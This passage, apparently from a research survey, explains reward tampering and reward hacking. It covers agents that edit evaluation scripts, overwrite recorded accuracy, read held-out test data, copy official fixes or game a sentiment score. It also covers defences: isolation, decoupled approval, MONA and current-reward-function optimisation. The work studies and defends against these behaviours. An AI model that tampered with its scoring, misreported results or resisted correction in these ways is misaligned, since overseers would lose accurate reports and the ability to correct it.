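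In the diabetes simulation, penalties on action probabilities gave no improvement over the reference policy, while the new penalty cut that policy's losses by about a third. This is good evidence that comparing visits works better. However, the results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing it required measuring the true reward. The theorem's recommended strength also depends on $r$, which the designers would have to estimate.

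The theorem guarantees a higher true reward, but the agent may still tamper. Suppose the robot's reference policy splits its time almost evenly between the two routes and covers the camera on 0.1% of steps, which gives $r \approx 0.83$. With the recommended strength, the best policy crosses the wet floor on about 95.5% of steps and covers the camera on the other 4.5%. It sorts 38 parcels per shift instead of 30, so the theorem holds, but it covers the camera about 45 times as often as before.

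### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

The reference policy for a language model is usually another language model, trained to predict what people write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that an agent can stay close to this model without staying close to the people it imitates. If people never cover the camera but the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to doing so, an agent that copies the model exactly has a divergence of 0 from the model and an infinite divergence from the people.

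Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator $\xi$ of trusted people. When a simple event $E$ occurs for the first time, there is a policy that earns more than $v$, for any $v$ below the maximum, and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \xi) \;<\; \frac{k + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))}{\log 2}.$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument, $U$ is the agent's objective, $\xi(h)$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and $k$ is a small constant. The bound has no term for how the people would have behaved.

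The proof uses nearly the same device as the booby-trapped world. The imitator can't exclude a person who acts normally until $E$ and then pursues reward by any means, because such a person would have produced the same data. The agent here can exploit that possibility, whereas the pessimistic agent avoids $E$ because of a possibility it can't exclude. More data hardly helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

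If an agent can get near-maximal reward only by seizing control of the reward, it could wait for some simple new event and then seize control while staying within a fairly small divergence budget. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it.

To see whether the problem appears in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral, an openly available language model, to play a teacher, and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They capped the divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 units per conversation. The teacher often learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral. A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000, and probably fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. Another language model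 judged the original teacher's conversations better than those of the teacher trained under the tighter cap in about 85% of comparisons. The silence is gaming rather than tampering, but it shows that an agent can stay within the cap and still switch to a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever choose.

These findings don't contradict those of Laidlaw and colleagues, who measure distance from the reference policy itself and assume it is a reasonable baseline. Their $\chi^2$ penalty would also discourage the switch more strongly than a KL penalty. If a policy always takes an action that the reference policy takes with probability one in 22,000, its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 10, but its $\chi^2$ divergence is about 22,000. The penalty is still finite, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

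Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the people it imitates. The remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, requiring an agent to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the people, so actions they never take keep a probability of 0. Nobody has found an efficient way to compute the imitator.

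### Models that already know how to tamper

All these methods try to keep an agent from discovering how to tamper. A pretrained language model has been trained on text about test suites, graders and how to fool them, so it may have little left to discover. In an early sign of this, models in a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues occasionally rewrote their own reward function. Reinforcement learning can make such rare behaviour common, as it did in the programming experiments by Wong, Engels and Nanda.

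The untrained model tampers in 0.09% of answers, so a batch of 256 answers contains at least one attempt about 21% of the time, and 20 batches contain one about 99% of the time. Ordinary sampling therefore finds the tampering without deliberate exploration. A penalty for moving away from the original model is weak protection, because a model that tampered in every answer would have a divergence of only about 7 nats per answer. Pessimism is also less effective when the agent already understands cameras, because it would give very little weight to a world in which covering one ends all reward, so $\beta$ would have to be even closer to 1.

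Training still matters a great deal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and found substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which had undergone further reinforcement learning. Wu and Tang chose models from before such training became standard, but those models also learned to replace their tests.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on timing, from 325 training runs on programming problems. The models could overwrite the tests or write code that handled only the visible examples. The researchers measured the *onset* of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the answers used one of these exploits. A model that hacked more often at the start didn't necessarily reach onset earlier, and onset varied between repeated runs of the same training recipe.

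Two choices that affect exploration also affected when hacking began. Sampling more answers per problem could make it start earlier, plausibly because the model was more likely to stumble on a rare trick and earn a reward for it. Starting with easy problems also tended to make it start earlier, perhaps because the hard ones then came together at the end, when few honest answers could compete with the trick. Deng and colleagues built a simulator from small runs to predict when hacking would begin, and used it to choose four better orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Limits on exploration therefore still help, but mostly by delaying hacking. The delay gives developers time to stop training before hacking takes over, if they can detect it.

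Developers of the largest models face the same problem. Deng and colleagues, citing an August 2026 statement by Anthropic, write that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. A forum commentary, *anthropic has some alignment problems*, reports that the company paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

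Many of these exploits don't look unusual. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents assigned to repair or write software. One used a standard command to look up the official fix in the project's version history, and others copied finished code from a leftover build folder or a parallel source directory. This is closer to gaming than to tampering, but it shows why caution about novelty has limits. Programmers read version histories every day, so the command has plenty of precedents and stays close to what people do. It is also easy to undo. In response, the developers deleted the histories and leftover copies, and they isolated and restored the test files so that the agents' changes couldn't affect the score.

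## Can the reward channel be isolated, or the agent given no reason to corrupt it?

Developers can isolate an agent's test files to remove its means of changing the score, or they can leave those means in place and change the training so that tampering brings the agent no benefit. Neither approach requires a list of tampering actions, though isolation requires a list of everything the score depends on.

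### Scoring with code the agent can't change

Language-model agents that do machine-learning work can often edit the code that scores them. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how often they use this access to tamper. They set three tasks (predicting credit risk, classifying images and classifying the sentiment of text) for agents built on two open models, TinyLlama and Qwen. Each episode ran as follows:

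1. The agent received a fresh workspace with data, a training script and an evaluation script.
2. It proposed edits to these files. The system applied them and ran both scripts.
3. The system logged which files the training script had read, and compared the reported score with a reference score.

An agent could cheat by editing the evaluation script or by letting the training script read the held-out test data. Atinafu and Cohen tested four access rules against scripted attacks of both kinds, running 120 episodes for each rule with each model. The results were the same for both models.

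| Access rule | Editing the evaluator | Reading test data in training |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Always worked | Always worked |
| External code computes the score | Never worked | Always worked |
| Training can't read test data | Always worked | Never worked |
| Both restrictions | Never worked | Never worked |

They also ran unscripted agents and asked them only to improve the score. These agents edited the evaluator in half of the episodes and never tried to read the test data during training. Half of the episodes ended with a compromised score when the agents could edit the evaluator, and none did when external code computed the score.

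That zero follows from the design, because the system ignored the copy of the script that the agents could edit. The attempt rate is more informative, but Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, so some attempts may have been clumsy rather than strategic. They also pooled two agent designs, so a rate of one half could mean that one design always edited the script and the other never did. Nobody trained these agents on the score, and doing so might have made tampering more common.

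External scoring increased the median runtime by 25 to 31%. The two restrictions together added only about 2% for a control agent that edited nothing, because it triggered fewer evaluations than active agents and each evaluation required trusted checks. The system never flagged the control agent for tampering. But its log can miss files that a script reads through a separate process, and the study did not cover agents that break out of the workspace.

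### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Isolation is harder when the agent's job is to edit the surrounding software. A self-improving agent modifies its harness, the code that runs the language model, measures its performance and records the results. It then tests the new version and may build on it in later rounds. In one example from *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, two lines in an otherwise harmless change overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

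The audit used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to examine published records from five systems. The last column gives the average number of tampering edits that the final best agent had inherited or introduced.

| System | Iterations with tampering | Tampering edits in the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
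| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

ScientistOne edits its task workspace, not its own harness. In HyperAgents and DGM, some edits from the first ten iterations remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

These rates are estimates. In a test with planted edits, Luna found 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless edits made to look similar, so false alarms are more likely in iterations with many edits. The definition of tampering also includes incomplete records and results credited to the wrong version, even if they didn't raise the score, so the 84.6% for ADAS is not a rate of deliberate score inflation.

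The audit shows that locking the scoring code would not be enough. Evaluation accounted for 59% of the findings in HyperAgents, but in ADAS the largest share, 42%, concerned the code that runs the agent. Designers would also have to protect the records and the procedure that selects the next version, and the agent could no longer improve any part they protected.

### Isolation as a fixed shield

A rule that blocks writing to the evaluator works like a shield that forbids the same actions in every state. Enforcing the rule doesn't require predicting what an edit would do or judging whether it is tampering. In the notation of corrupt-feedback MDPs, the designers remove actions until $c(s,k,D) = D$ in every state the agent can still reach. If they succeed, the system has the secure feedback that would otherwise have to be assumed.

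But the agent's work has to affect the reward, or the reward would carry no information about that work, so isolation can never be complete. The agent that switched off part of a Lean proof check exploited this by submitting altered source code.

The reward channel is harder to isolate in physical tasks. The sorting robot's designers could put the camera behind glass and run the counting program on a separate computer, but the camera needs a clear view of the belt, and the robot can block that view with a tall parcel. A personal assistant has to talk to the user whose ratings train it, so no access rule can keep the two apart. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. These defences also leave the agent with a reason to look for a way around them.

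### Acting on one action and learning from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action that corrupts the feedback also gets the credit for the corrupted feedback. Decoupled approval, the method that Uesato and colleagues tested alongside their tampering detector, breaks this link. The feedback is a supervisor's *approval*, a score for how good an action is once its long-term consequences are taken into account. The agent therefore only has to maximise the immediate score. One step of training works as follows:

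1. In state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi_\theta$: an action $a$ to take and a query $k$ to ask about.
2. It takes $a$, which leads to state $s'$.
3. The supervisor's approval of the query is $\delta(s,k)$, and the agent receives a possibly corrupted version, $\tilde d$.
4. The algorithm adjusts the probability of $k$, not of $a$, through the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

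Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $\alpha$ for the step size. Suppose tampering adds an amount $b(s')$ to the approval, and this amount depends on the state that the agent has reached but not on the query. The average update is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + b(s'))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[b(s')]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

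The last term is a product because $s'$ depends on $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$. Its second factor is zero, since the probabilities of all queries add up to 1:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

The corruption therefore cancels on average, whatever its size, although larger corruption makes individual updates noisier. In ordinary training, $k$ and $a$ are the same action, so the expectation can't be split and the corruption remains in the average update.

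Suppose a supervisor gives the sorting robot 1 for the long route, 2 for crossing the wet floor and 0 for covering the camera, and that covering the camera adds 10 to whatever score the system records at that step. In ordinary training, covering the camera scores 10, the highest of the three. With decoupled approval, if the robot covers the camera on a fraction $p$ of steps, the average scores are $1 + 10p$ for the long route, $2 + 10p$ for crossing and $10p$ for covering the camera, so crossing still scores highest.

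The counting program could not supply these scores, because it can't count parcels that the robot never sorted. Someone has to judge an action without seeing its result, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge may be harder than judging what the agent did.

The method was tested on the apple-collecting task in REALab, where the agent can push the blocks that store its feedback. The supervisor did not try to penalise tampering.

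| Training on approval | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks. The decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbed them no more often and earned almost as high a return. Q-learning needs an extra correction because it keeps a separate estimate for each action and updates the estimates more often for actions it queries more often. Without this correction, its tampering rate was 19%.

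The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the secure true reward. The results therefore show what happens when the supervisor judges well but the approval is delivered insecurely. Each agent needed up to about 100 million steps of experience, far more than a person could rate.

### Corruptions that don't cancel

The proof doesn't cover what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback only for queries about themselves. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good without changing the user's other opinions.

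Suppose covering the camera adds 10 to the approval only when the robot is asking about that action. If the robot covers the camera on a fraction $p$ of steps, the average approval for covering it is $10p$. A robot that covers it on 1% of steps receives an average of 0.1 for doing so and learns to stop. One that starts out covering it half the time receives 5, more than for any honest action, and learns to cover it all the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that this is why the method often works even when the conditions of their proof don't hold, as long as tampering is rare enough at each step, but they leave a proof to future work. A language model that already tampers often would be a poor starting point for training with this method.

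Some corruptions destroy the information in the feedback. If the agent permanently replaced every score with the same number, no algorithm could learn anything more from the scores.

### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

Approval reduced tampering in REALab even without decoupling, because the agents had no incentive to plan ahead to tamper. They threw the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the agent must combine at least two steps.

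An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest $r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$, where $v$ is the reward it expects from the next state onwards. A MONA agent instead maximises

$$r(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^A$ is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. It gains nothing by preparing a trick that will pay off later.

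For the sorting robot, putting a tall parcel in front of the camera earns no reward at that step, and the overseer sees no use in it, so the robot keeps sorting. But covering the lens by hand immediately earns the reward for ten parcels, and MONA doesn't prevent this unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs the gain.

In the sensor-tampering test, Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole on a small grid for a reward of 1. A camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push two boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using data released by the original researchers, that ordinary training led to blocking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, these figures were 0% and 99.9%.

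The approval in this test was close to ideal because it came from a policy that already did the task as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to it, the agent had to look more steps ahead to solve the task, and looking too far ahead brought the camera-blocking back. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate number of steps gave good performance without tampering. Training with MONA also removed the camera-blocking when the starting policy already did it, which matters for models that can already tamper when training begins.

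In another MONA experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then bad code that passed them. With MONA, its observed reward was lower, but its code did better on proper tests it never saw.

In MONA, the overseer must not base approval on what happens afterwards. If the overseer carried out every plan in the real world and scored the result, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, and a decision was then based on the summary. When approval depended on how well a frozen model's decision turned out, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on these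 hints.

In practice, approval would probably come from a learned model, and there is little evidence on how well this works. Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with classifiers trained to recognise intended and tampering behaviour. The best run had no tampering, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so longer training could lead to either competence or tampering.

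MONA also gives no guarantee against multi-step hacking. If setting up a hack happens to earn immediate reward, the agent may do it for that reason and then exploit the result. The method also excludes good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to Go experts. Farquhar and colleagues thought in early 2025 that MONA wasn't yet worth this loss, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm. Reports from 2026 that loopholes were appearing faster than developers could fix them weaken that argument.

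### Judging the future by today's reward function

Designers can also let the agent plan far ahead but fix the standard by which it judges the future. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. Let $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ be the score that the reward function installed at time $t$ gives to state $S_t$. At time $k$, an ordinary agent and a current-reward-function agent maximise, respectively,

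$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gains by installing a reward function that always returns the maximum. An agent that evaluates the resulting future with its current reward function gains nothing from the change, because that function gives no extra reward for a future where the work is undone.

A new reward function would still change what the agent does later, and designers have to decide whether the agent should take this into account. Everitt and colleagues work through the options for the agent that wrongly favours rocks over diamonds until its user corrects it:

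| Agent | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
| Current function, anticipates changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignores future changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that anticipates changes to its reward function protects it from accidents, but also from corrections by its designers. The agent that ignores such changes has no reason to prevent or cause a correction, provided that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

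This method does not remove the robot's incentive to cover the camera, because the current reward function already counts a dark image as ten parcels. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that knows its hand is over the lens would not believe that it had sorted ten parcels. The reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, which may be difficult if they are spread across a neural network. The robot would also need enough information to keep track of the parcels.

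Opryshko and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no earlier work had tested the general idea in practice. Their method tests it, because the agent uses its current estimates to decide which new experience to learn from.

### Adding constraints and shields

Designers should be able to combine decoupled approval with a shield, as well as with the detector that Uesato and colleagues recommend. The cancellation requires only that the queried action $k$ comes from the policy and that the executed action $a$ is independent of $k$, so a shield can replace $a$ without bringing back the incentive to tamper. The robot can learn that its supervisor disapproves of covering the camera without ever covering it, because it doesn't carry out the actions it asks about.

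Cost limits need more care because a Lagrange multiplier depends on the total cost. A constant added to every score cancels when training compares one action with another, but it still changes the total. Suppose tampering lowers the recorded cost by 0.25 at every step. A robot that crosses the wet floor ten times in a 20-step shift would have a recorded cost of $10 - 20 \times 0.25 = 5$ and appear to meet its limit of 5. Designers would therefore have to isolate the cost record even if the policy learns from decoupled feedback.

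MONA and shields can each address tampering that the other misses. A shield can block single actions that the designers anticipated, such as covering the lens by hand, while MONA removes the incentive for longer schemes that nobody anticipated. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate, which should also make it easier to label for a shield. A limit on total cost is less compatible with MONA. To respect such a limit, an agent normally learns how its present actions affect later costs, which could also teach it to disable the cost sensor at the start of a shift. A separate limit on each step's cost doesn't create that incentive.
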